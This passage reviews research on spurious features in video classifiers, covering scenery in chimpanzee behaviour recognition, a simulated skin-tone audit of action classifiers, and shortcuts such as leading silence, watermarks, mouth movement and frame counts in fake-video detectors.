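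The pattern is consistent with subtraction reducing dependence on familiar scenery. But the finished network can still use the background, and no test in the paper measures how much it does. Brookes and colleagues also tried adding the background, by combining the features of a network trained on full clips with those of one trained on empty clips. At new locations this raised the 3D ResNet-50 to 39.17, nearly three points higher than with subtraction. Two networks together often do better than one, so a fair control would combine two networks that were both trained on full clips. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that scenery is only misleading. For MViT-V2, adding the background gave 38.09, slightly less than subtracting it.

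### Deleting the background

In *The PanAf-SBR Dataset*, Braszczok, Brookes and colleagues (2026) removed the background from videos of wild great apes. Their dataset has 600 camera-trap videos and labels each ape's behaviour separately, using 16 categories, seven of them social, such as grooming and carrying. They trained and tested AlphaChimp, a network that finds each ape and classifies its behaviour, first on the original videos and then on copies in which everything except the apes was black. The test videos all came from camera locations not used in training.

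| Videos | Mean average precision | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.72% | 25.82% | 21.53% | 20.02% |
| Background blacked out | 28.11% | 31.95% | 40.77% | 33.21% |

Recall is the share of real cases that the network finds, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number. According to the table, deleting the background made the network much worse on the first measure and better on the other three.

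This is possible, because average precision depends on the whole ranking, whereas the other measures count only predictions that score above a fixed threshold, here 0.5. The example of ten clips, four of which show climbing, can produce the same pattern:

| Classifier | Ranks of the climbing clips | Clips above 0.5 | Average precision | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 4, 5 | top 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
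| B | 2, 3, 9, 10 | top 3 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Classifier A ranks the clips better but scores them too low, so three climbing clips fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would fix this. Classifier B ranks two climbing clips last, so any threshold low enough to include them would accept every other clip too.

The three improvements, however, are probably a copying error. The paper reports the same gains, 6.13, 19.24 and 13.19 points, for an unrelated experiment in which AlphaChimp trained first on zoo chimpanzees, and two experiments are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on three measures. The fall in mean average precision is more trustworthy because it agrees with a separate table of scores by type of behaviour. Weighting those scores by the number of behaviours of each type (eight for movement and posture, seven social and one for interacting with the camera)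 gives 49.72% and 28.11%.

AlphaChimp was trained on the blacked-out videos, so unfamiliarity with black surroundings can't explain most of the drop. The score for movement and posture fell from 55.40% to 31.14%. But the black area also covers the branch an ape hangs from, which is part of what "hanging" means, much as HAT removes the mug from a drinker's hand. The score for interacting with the camera fell from 44.07% to 0.14%, which looks more like a failure of the masked format than a loss of useful scenery. Scores for three social behaviours improved, with the largest gain, 17.88 points, for being carried. Braszczok and colleagues suggest that the position of two touching bodies stands out better without clutter.

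Because the researchers retrained AlphaChimp, the drop shows only that the surroundings contain useful information, even at cameras the network has never seen.

### When is a tree spurious?

A chimpanzee can climb a tree only if one is present, so a tree in the video is real evidence of climbing. Brookes and colleagues themselves list trees for climbing, paths for travel and termite mounds for feeding as features that predict behaviour. Whether a classifier should use these features depends partly on the meaning of "spurious", which researchers define differently. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 papers and found four common reasons for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person wouldn't use it, or it causes harm. Only 4% of the papers used a causal definition. Trees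 fairly clearly don't count as spurious under the first and third reasons, since they are relevant to climbing and a human observer would look for them.

The most common reason, in 44% of the papers, was failure on new data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) makes this idea precise. A feature is stable if the probability of the label, given the feature, is the same in every environment. For example, if 30% of clips with a large tree show climbing at one location, the tree is a stable feature only if the figure is also 30% at every other location. Otherwise it is unstable, which is what the paper means by spurious.

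By this standard, the chimpanzee backgrounds contain both kinds of feature. The 3D ResNet-50 trained on empty scenes kept 38% of its lead over the no-vision baseline when tested at new locations. The rest of the lead need not have come from unstable links, because a network may also fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of tree. MViT-V2 kept 51% of its lead and the 2D ResNet-50 only 22%, even though the links between scenery and behaviour were the same for all three networks, so the loss at new locations partly reflects how well a network recognises scenery.

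Field observations avoid this problem because people record the behaviour directly. In *Wild chimpanzee behavior suggests that a savanna-mosaic habitat did not support the ...*, Drummond-Clarke, Kivell and colleagues (2022) followed 13 adult chimpanzees for 15 months in the Issa Valley in Tanzania, a mixture of open woodland and denser forest. The chimpanzees did more of their moving on the ground in the woodland than in the forest, as expected where trees are further apart. But this pattern did not hold between sites, as the Issa chimpanzees did less of their moving on the ground than those at three more forested sites. The researchers suggest that large feeding trees, predators and steep terrain may keep them off the ground.

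The new locations in *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* are new cameras, which are a weaker test than a new region. A classifier that learned to associate open vegetation with ground travel at Issa would pass a test at a new camera in the same valley but could fail in another country. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify the new conditions under which a correlation has to hold, and that no correlation could hold under all of them.

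Some links between site and behaviour are local, as tool use shows. In *Sticks and Stones*, Kalan, Arandjelovic and colleagues (2026) studied nut cracking, algae fishing and stone throwing at four West African sites, three of which belong to the same research programme as the PanAf footage. As far as they know, each community does only one of the three. A classifier could therefore name the tool behaviour just by recognising the site, but this would fail in a community with different habits. The researchers also placed some cameras where they expected to film particular behaviour, so part of the correlation comes from how they collected the data.

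An unstable feature can still be useful at sites where it predicts the label. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes relearning the relationship between the feature and the label at each new site, without new labels. For the chimpanzee videos, a classifier would first label the new clips using stable features, perhaps the animal's movement, and then use those imperfect labels to learn how the local trails and streams relate to the label. The paper proves that this works if the stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known. That condition may well fail here, because the shape of a tree affects how a chimpanzee climbs it.

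Even a classifier that passes the test at every site could miss a change in how chimpanzees at one site behave, which is what conservationists want to detect. If a population stopped climbing while its trees remained, a classifier that relied on the trees would keep labeling the videos as climbing. For this purpose, the link between trees and climbing has to hold over time as well as between sites, and nobody can assume that in advance.

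A more practical rule would let the classifier use the tree to decide what a visible chimpanzee is doing, but require low scores for every behaviour when the chimpanzee is absent. Real pairs are well suited to checking this. Adding some empty clips with no behaviour labels to the training set could help a network learn the rule.

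## Simulated actors who differ only in skin tone

It is hard to test with real footage whether an action classifier responds to skin tone, because two people can't make exactly the same movement. If two actors each turn a cartwheel and get different labels, the cause may be their skin tone, but it may also be their timing, their clothes or the light. In *Are we SMPLy biased?*, a master's thesis supervised by Jan van Gemert and Pascal Benschop at Delft University of Technology, Băltărețu (2025) solved this problem by simulating the actors.

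Skin tone is a clearer case of a spurious feature than the trees in the chimpanzee videos. It is irrelevant to what a cartwheel is, a person judging the movement wouldn't use it, and a classifier that does use it could treat people unfairly. These are three of the four reasons Bell and Wang found in the literature for calling a feature spurious.

### One movement, seven skins

The simulator, BEDLAM, starts from motion capture, a recording of how a real person's joints moved. It applies the recording to a digital body and adds simulated clothes. The skin colour comes from a texture, a flat picture that the software wraps around the body. Băltărețu stored the position of every point on the body in every frame, then rendered the clip again with a different texture. The movement, clothes, camera and scene are identical in each version.

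All the versions also come from the same process, so traces of editing can't easily explain why two of them get different labels. By contrast, when HAT pastes a violinist onto a ski slope, only the edited video has cut-out edges.

Băltărețu decided against filming actors because timing, posture and lighting would vary, and against using video generators because they might change other details along with the skin tone.

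The resulting dataset, Ctrl-A-Bias, combines:

- 20 actions whose names in the motion recordings resemble Kinetics-400 labels;
- 10 clips of movement for each action;
- 7 categories of skin texture, which the supplier calls African, Asian, Hispanic, Indian, Middle Eastern, South East Asian and white;
- 2 camera positions, about one metre and six metres from the actor;
- 3 backgrounds: an autumn park, a grey city square and a stadium.

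Every combination appears once, which makes 20 × 10 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 8,400 clips. Each clip lasts 4 to 10 seconds and shows one person.

### Most of the simulated actions went unrecognised

Băltărețu tested five classifiers trained on Kinetics-400, without further training on simulated video. The table gives their accuracy with the best and worst choices of camera position and background for each action. Random guessing among the 400 labels would give 0.25% accuracy.

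| Classifier | Best settings | Worst settings |
|---|---|---|
| TC-CLIP | 38% | 6% |
| MViT | 12% | 1% |
| SlowFast | 10% | 1% |
| X3D | 7% | 0% |
| Slow | 4% | 1% |

TC-CLIP extends CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to follow change over time. Băltărețu kept TC-CLIP, MViT and SlowFast for the skin-tone test and dropped the other two because their accuracy was "near-random". That description is too harsh, since even 4% is 16 times the chance level, and X3D was only three points behind SlowFast. The three classifiers Băltărețu kept were also wrong most of the time, which is a more serious problem. In the HAT study, a larger version of SlowFast was 78.1% accurate on real Kinetics-400 videos.

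The missing context may explain much of this. Each clip shows only one person, even when the action is hugging. The thesis doesn't describe any props, so the actors probably golf without clubs and drink without cups. The clips would then resemble the mimed actions in Mimetics, where a standard classifier scored 8.6%.

Camera position and background also had a large effect. Cartwheels, jogging and yoga were harder to recognise from one metre away, because arms and legs left the frame, while drinking and crying were easier. In the autumn park, the classifiers tended to predict a few labels, such as golf, regardless of the movement. To limit these effects, Băltărețu used only the best camera position and background for each action in the skin-tone test. That left 1,400 clips across 20 actions, or 200 sets of seven.

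### Counting changed labels

The main measure is the divergence rate between two skin tones:

divergence rate = movements that get different labels with the two skin tones ÷ all movements

Here is an invented example with five movements:

| Movement | Label with lighter skin | Label with darker skin | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartwheel | cartwheeling | capoeira | yes |
| Jog | jogging | jogging | no |
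| Squat | lunge | squat | yes |
| Drink | singing | yawning | yes |
| Yoga | yoga | yoga | no |

Three of the five labels differ, so the divergence rate is 60%. Yet the classifier is right three times out of five with either skin tone. When the skin tone changes, it gets the cartwheel wrong instead of right and the squat right instead of wrong, and it gets the drink wrong both times. A high divergence rate therefore doesn't mean the classifier is less accurate for one group.

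Seven skin tones make 21 pairs. Băltărețu charts how often labels changed for each pair and gives no figures in the text, but reports that all three classifiers changed some labels and that TC-CLIP had the highest rate for every pair. The chart lists the pairs from African and white to Middle Eastern and white, apparently in order of rate. Pairs with very different tones mostly come first and pairs with similar tones last, so the rate seems to depend on how much the colour changes.

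TC-CLIP was also the most accurate classifier, and Băltărețu suggests that greater accuracy may reduce fairness. A simpler explanation is that a classifier can have a low divergence rate because it recognises few actions. For example, a classifier that labels every clip in the park as golf has a divergence rate of zero, although its labels don't depend on the movement at all. MViT and SlowFast recognised far fewer actions than TC-CLIP, which may explain some of their stability. A fairer comparison would count only movements that a classifier labels correctly with at least one skin tone.

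### The cartwheel and the capoeira label

In one example from the thesis, a classifier labels a lighter-skinned actor's movement "cartwheeling" and a darker-skinned actor's identical movement "capoeira". Capoeira is an Afro-Brazilian martial art that combines dance and acrobatics, so the mistake looks like a racial association. In a second example, the label changes from "jumpstyle dancing" to "juggling soccer ball", and this change has no such obvious interpretation.

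Capoeira includes cartwheels, so the two labels probably already had similar scores, and a small change could have reversed their order. One pair of clips can't show whether darker skin generally makes the "capoeira" label more likely. To find out, Băltărețu would need to count how often clips with each skin tone received that label across all the cartwheels.

It would also help to know whether the people in the Kinetics capoeira videos have darker skin than those in the cartwheel videos. Băltărețu tried to estimate the mix of skin colours in the training data with a program that predicts race from faces. This worked reasonably well, but YouTube no longer hosts many of the videos. Băltărețu wanted people to be able to run the audit without access to the training videos, so the final version omits this step.

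Action classifiers can learn such associations when the training data contain them. *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025) describes a training set in which 95% of the videos of every action but one showed people perceived as male. For the remaining action, chosen at random, 95% showed people perceived as female. This lowered overall accuracy and opened a gap between the two groups, and so did swapping the genders. But the skew was deliberate and extreme, so we can't infer from the result how strong such associations are in Kinetics.

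### Sensitivity is not the same as bias against a group

Băltărețu tested whether some pairs of skin tones caused significantly more changes than others. Several pairs had p-values below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. With 21 pairs, about one per classifier should fall below the threshold by chance. Băltărețu therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 21, or about 0.0024. After the correction, nearly all of the significant results were no longer significant.

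In the audit, the classifiers' labels changed when only the skin texture did, which supports the claim that they are sensitive to appearance but doesn't establish that they are biased against any group. The thesis nevertheless answers the question in its title with "yes, we are", partly on the general ground that models reflect the biases of the people who train them. Its results section suggests more cautiously that the classifiers may be "appearance-sensitive but not selectively biased".

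Even a significant result would not have shown bias, because the divergence rate measures only how often African and white actors get different labels, not which of them gets the wrong one. A test for bias has to compare how many movements a classifier recognises only with lighter skin and how many it recognises only with darker skin. If there are 40 such movements and skin tone doesn't matter, they should split roughly 20 to 20. A split of 27 to 13 would be significant in a single test, but after correction for 21 pairs, the split would have to be at least 30 to 10.

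The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers are fair. At 10% accuracy, SlowFast recognises only about 20 of 200 movements, so few correct predictions could become wrong when skin tone changes. Băltărețu also notes that the simulation may not be realistic enough to reveal a bias. One planned comparison between darker and lighter skin would have a better chance of finding an effect than 21 separate ones, and comparing the scores for the correct label would detect shifts too small to change the prediction.

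### The missing control edit

The audit also lacks a control edit, such as changing the colour of the actor's shirt. If that changed about as many labels as changing the skin tone, the classifier would be unstable in general, not especially sensitive to skin. A shirt can cover more of the picture than the actor's bare skin, so a fair control would match the skin edit in area and amount of change. A slight change in lighting could also serve as a control.

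The classifiers' predictions may be unstable on these clips. They are mostly wrong, which suggests that the clips are out-of-distribution, and the top scores may be so close together that almost any edit can reverse their order.

Băltărețu planned to test clothing but dropped the idea because matching the clothes to those in the training videos was too complicated. A control doesn't need that match, and the existing clips may be enough. Some actions had too few motion recordings, so Băltărețu varied the clothing texture to make up the ten clips. If the body and skin stay the same in those clips, comparing them would show how often clothing alone changes the label. Reusing recordings this way would also leave the dataset with fewer than 200 distinct movements, which weakens the statistics further.

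The supplier provides between 3 and 12 skin textures per category for each sex, and Băltărețu drew one at random for every clip. Another control would be to render the same movement with two textures from the same category, which would change the actor's skin but not the category. If the label changes about as often as it does between categories, the category itself explains little.

An earlier experiment in the thesis shows how instability can complicate a result. Băltărețu trained a small network to tell orbiting cubes from bouncing ones, using only red and blue cubes. It was about 70% accurate on new videos of red and blue cubes but only 30% accurate when some of the cubes were green. Performance improved considerably when Băltărețu varied the camera positions less, and Băltărețu concluded that viewpoint was the main problem. However, viewpoint can't fully explain the drop, because the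 two sets of test videos differed only in colour. Perhaps the varied viewpoints left the network so poorly trained that a new colour was enough to lower its accuracy.

### From simulated skin to real video

A simulator can change skin tone and hold everything else fixed, but its results apply to real footage only if the simulated people look real enough. *BEDLAM2.0* (Tesch, Becherini et al., 2025) added shoes, hair made of separate strands and a wide range of realistic camera movements to the simulator's data. Băltărețu used the earlier version and kept the camera still, but the web videos in Kinetics are often shot with moving cameras.

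Simulated skin may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) took skin colours from photographs of faces, applied them to digital humans and measured how far the rendered colours were from the originals. Across about 20,000 renderings, the errors were consistently larger for darker skin. They used a different system from BEDLAM, so the result may not apply to BEDLAM's actors. If it does, a classifier could make more mistakes on darker simulated actors because their skin looks less natural, and an audit would wrongly report this as bias against darker-skinned people.

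The amount of visible skin also matters. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, using one type of pedestrian per run. Skin tone and gender made little difference, but the detector always did worse on small bodies such as children's. Almost all the pedestrians were fully clothed, with only their faces and hands bare, so the skin-tone edit changed very few pixels. The researchers asked how clothing affects detection but had no data showing the same person in different clothes.

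### Audits with photographs and real people

Editing real photographs avoids the simulated look. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) uses an image generator to change the apparent race and gender of a face, with instructions to preserve the pose, clothing, expression and background. A model then has to choose between two versions of the same photograph to answer questions about income, education and perceived safety. Because only the face changes, its skin tone may no longer match the person's hands. In video, the new face would also have to stay consistent from frame to frame.

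*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) reports its results more informatively. It arranges pictures of four people in a grid, varies one attribute such as race, and averages over different positions in the grid so that position can't explain the result. The models it tests use a text prompt to direct attention within a picture. Prompts about crime favoured Black people more than prompts about occupations did. The difference was 0.092 for synthetic pictures, with an uncertainty range of 0.011 to 0.172, and 0.047 for real faces, with a range of 0.017 to 0.080. Unlike Băltărețu's p-values, these figures show the effect's direction, size and uncertainty, and they include a comparison with occupation prompts.

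For real video, the usual alternative is to compare groups of different people. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) did this with four models that accept video and sound. Their overall accuracy at recognising actions ranged from 61.1% to 83.9%, and accuracy varied little between demographic groups (standard deviations below 2.3%). But the models answered "standing" for 65.6% to 88.3% of the videos. If people in every group stand equally often, a model that always gives this answer will be equally accurate for all of them, even if it can't recognise any other action. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a person's appearance from differences in how and where each group was filmed.

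## Fake-video detectors that rely on silence, watermarks and file traces

The labels "real" and "fake" describe how a video was made, not what it shows. A fake may be a deepfake, in which software has replaced the face or voice in real footage, or a video that a generator produced from a written prompt. A detector, the classifier that assigns the label, should respond to traces of how the video was made. Few people can point to these traces in a good fake, unlike a visible action such as a skier's turn, so it is hard to check whether a detector has found them.

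Shortcuts are also unusually easy to find. Dataset makers tend to take real clips from one or two existing collections and make the fakes with a handful of programs, so the real and fake clips differ in length, frame rate, compression and sound as well as authenticity. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) showed a similar problem with still images, where fake-image detectors trained on a widely used benchmark learned the images' JPEG compression and size. These differences come from how people assembled a dataset, so they may be absent or reversed in the next one.

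### A moment of silence

In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) found a spurious feature in two of the most widely used deepfake datasets, FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. The fake clips begin with about 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, which the real ones lack. A viewer would hardly notice the silence, but it is enough on its own to separate real from fake almost perfectly.

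FakeAVCeleb contains about 21,000 clips of 500 people. Most of the clips have a fake picture, a fake voice or both. The dataset's makers used three programs to fake the picture but only one to fake the voice, which may be why the pause is so regular. *DeepFake Doctor* (Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach, 2025) checked each type of fake separately and found the pause in every type that has a fake voice.

Klemt and colleagues tested whether a full detector uses the pause by cutting it from the test clips and comparing the scores. Their detector, SIMBA, combines one network for the picture with another for the sound. Some versions learned only to tell real from fake, while others also learned to name the type of fake. Each version received 16 frames, either consecutive or spread over a longer stretch. The researchers trained every version with and without random starting points in the clips.

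The table gives results for clips with a real picture and a fake voice, a combination absent from the training clips. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake clip a higher fake score than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| SIMBA version | Fixed start, original clips | Fixed start, silence cut | Random start, original clips | Random start, silence cut |
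|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or fake, consecutive frames | 74.3% | 38.7% | 67.1% | 63.0% |
| Type of fake, consecutive frames | 100.0% | 53.7% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Real or fake, spread frames | 92.7% | 47.6% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| Type of fake, spread frames | 100.0% | 96.4% | 99.3% | 98.5% |

Three of the four versions trained without random starts fell to roughly chance level or below once the silence was removed. Training with random starts nearly eliminated the drop, because most training clips then began after the pause. The versions trained this way lost at most 4.1 points on the same trimmed clips, so trimming does little damage by itself.

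The version in the last row lost only 3.6 points even without random starts, although it had the same pause to learn from. The fake voices evidently contain other clues, and whether a network learns to use them seems to depend on details of the training. In tests on clips with a fake picture, every version lost less than 10 points, presumably because it could also use clues in the picture.

DeepSpeak v1, a newer dataset, has silences of varying length in both real and fake clips. Cutting these silences still lowered the average AUC of two SIMBA versions by 3.0 and 5.3 points, mostly because of two lip-syncing programs whose fakes make up most of the clips with the shortest silences.

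The link between silence and fakery can reverse from one dataset to another. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) describes an earlier case in ASVspoof 2019, a dataset of real and fake speech, where the real recordings had the longer silences. A detector that had learned from FakeAVCeleb to treat silence as a sign of fakery would tend to be wrong there.

Smeu and colleagues propose training on real clips only. The network learns how speech and lip movements normally fit together. Because it never receives a fake, it can't learn which accidental features go with fakes, including those nobody has discovered yet. The measured scores may be lower, however. AVAD, an earlier detector that trains without fakes, has an AUC of 79.2% on FakeAVCeleb, compared with 99.9% for a version of SIMBA in the ordinary test, though some of that gap may be due to the silence.

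### Adding and removing watermarks

Some video generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2, put a visible watermark on their output to show where it came from. Wang, Liu and Sun (2025) tested whether detectors depend on these watermarks in *RobustSora*. They collected 3,000 real videos without watermarks and 3,500 generated ones from Sora, Sora 2, Pika, Open-Sora 2 and KLing, and kept about a fifth of each group for testing.

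They then erased the watermarks from 700 generated test videos, filling in the picture behind them, and copied Sora 2's watermark onto 600 real test videos. Each edited video keeps the scene, movement and correct label of the original, since erasing a logo doesn't make a generated video real. Apart from the filled-in patch, only the watermark differs, so this is a counterfactual edit of a single feature.

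The ten detectors are three specialised ones (DeCoF, NSG-VD and D3), four transformers, and three language models that accept video. The table shows the share of videos each labelled correctly.

| Detector | Generated, watermark kept | Generated, watermark erased | Real, unmarked | Real, watermark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCoF | 73.1% | 66.5% | 78.9% | 71.6% |
| NSG-VD | 71.9% | 66.4% | 77.4% | 71.0% |
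| D3 | 69.5% | 63.0% | 74.9% | 67.5% |
| TimeSformer | 72.6% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| VideoSwin-T | 65.3% | 59.1% | 81.5% | 72.4% |
| MViT V2 | 76.4% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| DuB3D-FF | 78.4% | 69.3% | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26.1% | 22.4% | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4% | 51.8% | 76.4% | 73.8% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 71.2% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 53.5% |

Erasing the watermark lowered every detector's score by 3.7 to 9.4 points. Adding one lowered the scores of eight detectors by 6.4 to 9.0 points, while the changes for the two Qwen models were small enough to be due to chance. The effect is consistent but moderate, and most detectors still caught well over half of the generated videos after the watermark was erased.

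Because erasing a watermark leaves a patch of invented imagery, Wang and colleagues ran a control edit on six detectors. They repainted an equally large area elsewhere and left the watermark in place. Scores fell by 1.4 to 2.0 points, which suggests that roughly 4 to 7 points of the drop from erasing the watermark came from losing the watermark itself. The control may slightly understate the effect of repainting, because the detectors could still use the watermark to reach the right answer.

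The size of the drop also depended on the generator. In a comparison of four detectors, erasing the watermark lowered scores by 11 to 14 points on videos from Sora 2, which has the most prominent watermark, but by only about 3 to 6 points on videos from Pika and Open-Sora 2, some of which may not have had one. If repainting were the main cause, the drops should have been more similar across generators.

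The watermark test had no equivalent control. None of the real training videos had a watermark, so the detectors may have learned to associate any logo with generated video. Adding KLing's watermark had only a slightly smaller effect than adding Sora 2's, but KLing is also a video generator. A television channel's logo would have been a better test of whether any logo has this effect.

Shortcut learning may not explain the whole effect. D3 measures how the changes between frames vary over time and needs no training, so it can't have learned the watermark from these videos, yet its performance fell about as much as that of the other detectors. A logo that stays still while the scene moves could disturb D3's measurement directly.

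The other detectors showed some evidence of learning. MViT V2 and DuB3D-FF recovered about 40% of their losses in both tests when edited videos were added to the training set. But the new training set also contained repainted patches in videos labelled as generated, so the detectors may have learned to recognise the repainting.

A genuine watermark is good evidence that a video is generated, but relying on watermarks is a weakness in a detector that has to work on unmarked videos.

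### Real people who stop talking

Deepfake detectors can also respond to whether a real person is speaking or listening. In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) ran 16 published detectors on recordings of real conversations and compared four-second stretches of a person speaking with stretches of the same person listening. They measured the probability that a listening stretch gets a higher fake score than a speaking one, which should be 50% if talking makes no difference.

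On RealTalk, a collection of conversations from YouTube, the measure ranged from 52.3% to 86.2%, and all 16 detectors were above 50% by more than chance would explain. The same was true of 14 detectors on each of two other collections. Detectors that combine several frames showed the largest effects. With every detector set to the same overall false-alarm rate on RealTalk clips, the typical detector flagged 7.4% of the listening stretches and 2.8% of the speaking ones.

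This evidence is correlational. Comparing each person only with themselves rules out differences in face or skin, but people also move their heads and eyes differently when they listen. Adjusting statistically for mouth movement reduced the gap in scores by a median of 67% on RealTalk and by 61% and 49% on the other collections. Cascone and colleagues describe these reductions as associations, not causal effects.

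To get causal evidence, they re-animated only the lips in fake clips, using the mouth movements from a real video of the same person, and changed how far the lips moved. The table gives the share of fakes that two detectors caught.

| Detector | Still mouth | Normal movement | Doubled movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 93.5% | 77.8% | 50.3% |
| TALL | 72.3% | 49.8% | 29.0% |

The same program rendered all three versions with the same head movement, so rendering traces can't easily explain the differences. In another control, the researchers kept the mouth still but wide open. Detection stayed high, which suggests that the detectors respond to the mouth's movement rather than its shape.

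On real clips that the detectors had wrongly flagged as fake, doubling the lip movement corrected 73% of the errors for DFD-FCG and 32% for TALL, while freezing the mouth corrected almost none. These experiments cover only the two detectors whose scores followed mouth movement most consistently in the conversations. For the other 14, the evidence is still correlational.

All 16 detectors were trained on real videos from FaceForensics++, a dataset of 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes made with four methods. In the training clips, the mouth moves about a fifth less in the fakes than in the real videos. Only about ten of the 2,142 real clips measured have as little mouth movement as a typical listener on RealTalk. A network could therefore learn to treat a still mouth as a sign of a fake and misclassify hardly any of the real clips.

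To test this explanation, Cascone and colleagues retrained DFD-FCG on the same real videos but different fakes. When the fakes came from FaceSwap, which hardly changes mouth movement, the detector scored 51.6% on the measure of listening against speaking, which is close to no effect. When the fakes came from any one of the other three methods, it scored between 76.6% and 78.4%.

Because the four methods differ in other ways too, the researchers also varied the movement within each method. Training on the fakes with the most reduced mouth movement gave 79.5%, and training on those with the most faithful movement gave 70.2%. The change to the training data was controlled, although other flaws in the fakes may vary with the movement. The remaining effect at 70.2% is consistent with the shortage of real clips showing still faces.

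The FaceForensics++ test set can't reveal the problem because it has the same imbalance. The researchers adjusted the final layer of eight detectors to cancel the difference between listening and speaking. For seven of them, AUC on that test set changed by at most 0.12 points. The original and adjusted detectors are a real counterpart to the snow-heavy and motion-heavy classifiers, which scored identically on ordinary clips.

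### Telling real from generated without seeing the picture

In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much can be learned from a video file without decoding any pixels. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes from an earlier frame, or from both an earlier and a later one. The file records each frame's type, and the researchers trained a simple classifier using only the number of frames of each type.

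The classifier separated real from generated clips with an AUC of 99.9% on the benchmark GenVidBench and 99.7% on the benchmark AIGVDBench. On two other collections, its AUCs were 89.3% and 83.9%. In GenVidBench, a typical real clip has 250 frames and a typical generated one has 16, so frame count alone is nearly enough to tell them apart.

Most detectors receive decoded pictures, not these counts, but a clip's processing can affect the pictures too. ReStraV, a detector that measures how smoothly a network's internal features change over time, takes 24 frames from a two-second window. If a clip's frame rate is low, some of those frames are repeats. Most of the generated clips in GenVidBench run at 8 to 10 frames per second and the real ones at 30, so only generated clips have repeats.

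Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded every clip at 8 frames per second, in the same format and size. On the same clips, ReStraV's AUC fell from 85.2% to 60.1%. Its features separate GenVidBench's two collections of real videos with an AUC of 58.7%, so its remaining score was barely higher than its score for recognising a clip's source. The re-encoding may also have destroyed genuine traces of generation, in which case the drop overstates the role of the frame rate.

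A test on real clips alone avoids this problem. The researchers trained a classifier on ReStraV's features and set it to flag 5% of AIGVDBench's real clips as generated. It still flagged 5% after the clips were re-encoded at their original frame rate, but 72% after the same re-encoding at 8 frames per second. The first re-encoding is the control edit, so the lower frame rate must account for nearly all of the increase.

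Motion can be a shortcut for similar reasons. In *Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection*, Michels, Jorissen and Michiels (2026) examined four detectors that rely on motion. In the datasets used to evaluate them, generated videos usually move less from frame to frame than real ones. According to the abstract, all four detectors fell to near-random performance on a dataset without this difference, but Cakiroglu and colleagues describe the result as applying to three of them. A detector based on frequency patterns in the picture remained accurate on every dataset. *Real Data Lies* identifies another such difference, a gap in visual quality between the real and fake training clips.

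Some high scores do not come from the source. WaveRep, the detector introduced in *Seeing What Matters* (2025), is designed to recognise traces that generators leave in the pixels. A classifier trained on its frame scores had an AUC of 99.5% on GenVidBench before the re-encoding and 97.1% afterwards. The classifier also reached 98.1% after retraining on AIGVDBench, though WaveRep itself had been trained on output from two of the five generators in that test.

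Even this classifier wrongly flagged 24% to 27% of the real YouTube videos in one collection as fake. Those videos were in an older compression format, and converting them to the format of the other collections reduced the false alarms to at most 6%.

### Are shared formats and paired clips enough?

In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) converted every video in AIGVDBench to H.264 to reduce the risk from compression. They also matched each video from an openly available generator with a real one that has the same text description. Even so, frame counts alone gave an AUC of 99.7% on this benchmark. H.264 files can still differ in length, frame rate and the encoder's choice of frame types.

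Using identical encoder settings and comparing the same number of frames helps more. In experiments by Cakiroglu and colleagues, this lowered the frame-type classifier's AUC to 48.1% on GenVidBench, but only to 61–63% on the other three collections. The remaining signal came from the encoder, which chooses frame types partly by a clip's content.

Forcing the same pattern of frame types on every clip and dropping clips shorter than two seconds brought the AUC to exactly 50% everywhere, because every clip then had the same frame-type counts. Dropping the short clips removed a third of the AIGVDBench clips in the experiment, including every clip from two generators. The procedure also removes only this cue from the file, and differences in how people filmed, cut and compressed the clips remain in the pixels.

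In two projects on still images, Cakiroglu and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to pair each real image with its own reconstruction. The real image is passed through part of an image generator, which returns nearly the same picture with traces of the generator in it. This is a counterfactual edit for training, since both images have the same subject and source. The dataset maker still has to save both in the same format.

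Training on reconstructed videos should work well for detecting traces in the pixels, but it is less suited to detecting errors of content, such as a hand that passes through a table. A reconstructed video copies its movement from a real one, so the training data will contain few such errors. The detector could also learn to use traces specific to the reconstruction software as a new shortcut.

Of the four benchmarks that Cakiroglu and colleagues audited, only GenVidBench has two separate, labelled sources of real video, which make it possible to measure how easily a detector's features distinguish one source from the other. If they do so easily, the detector may be relying on spurious features, but a low score doesn't rule this out. ReStraV's original score on GenVidBench was far above its score for distinguishing the two real sources, yet most of its advantage disappeared when all the clips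 had the same frame rate.

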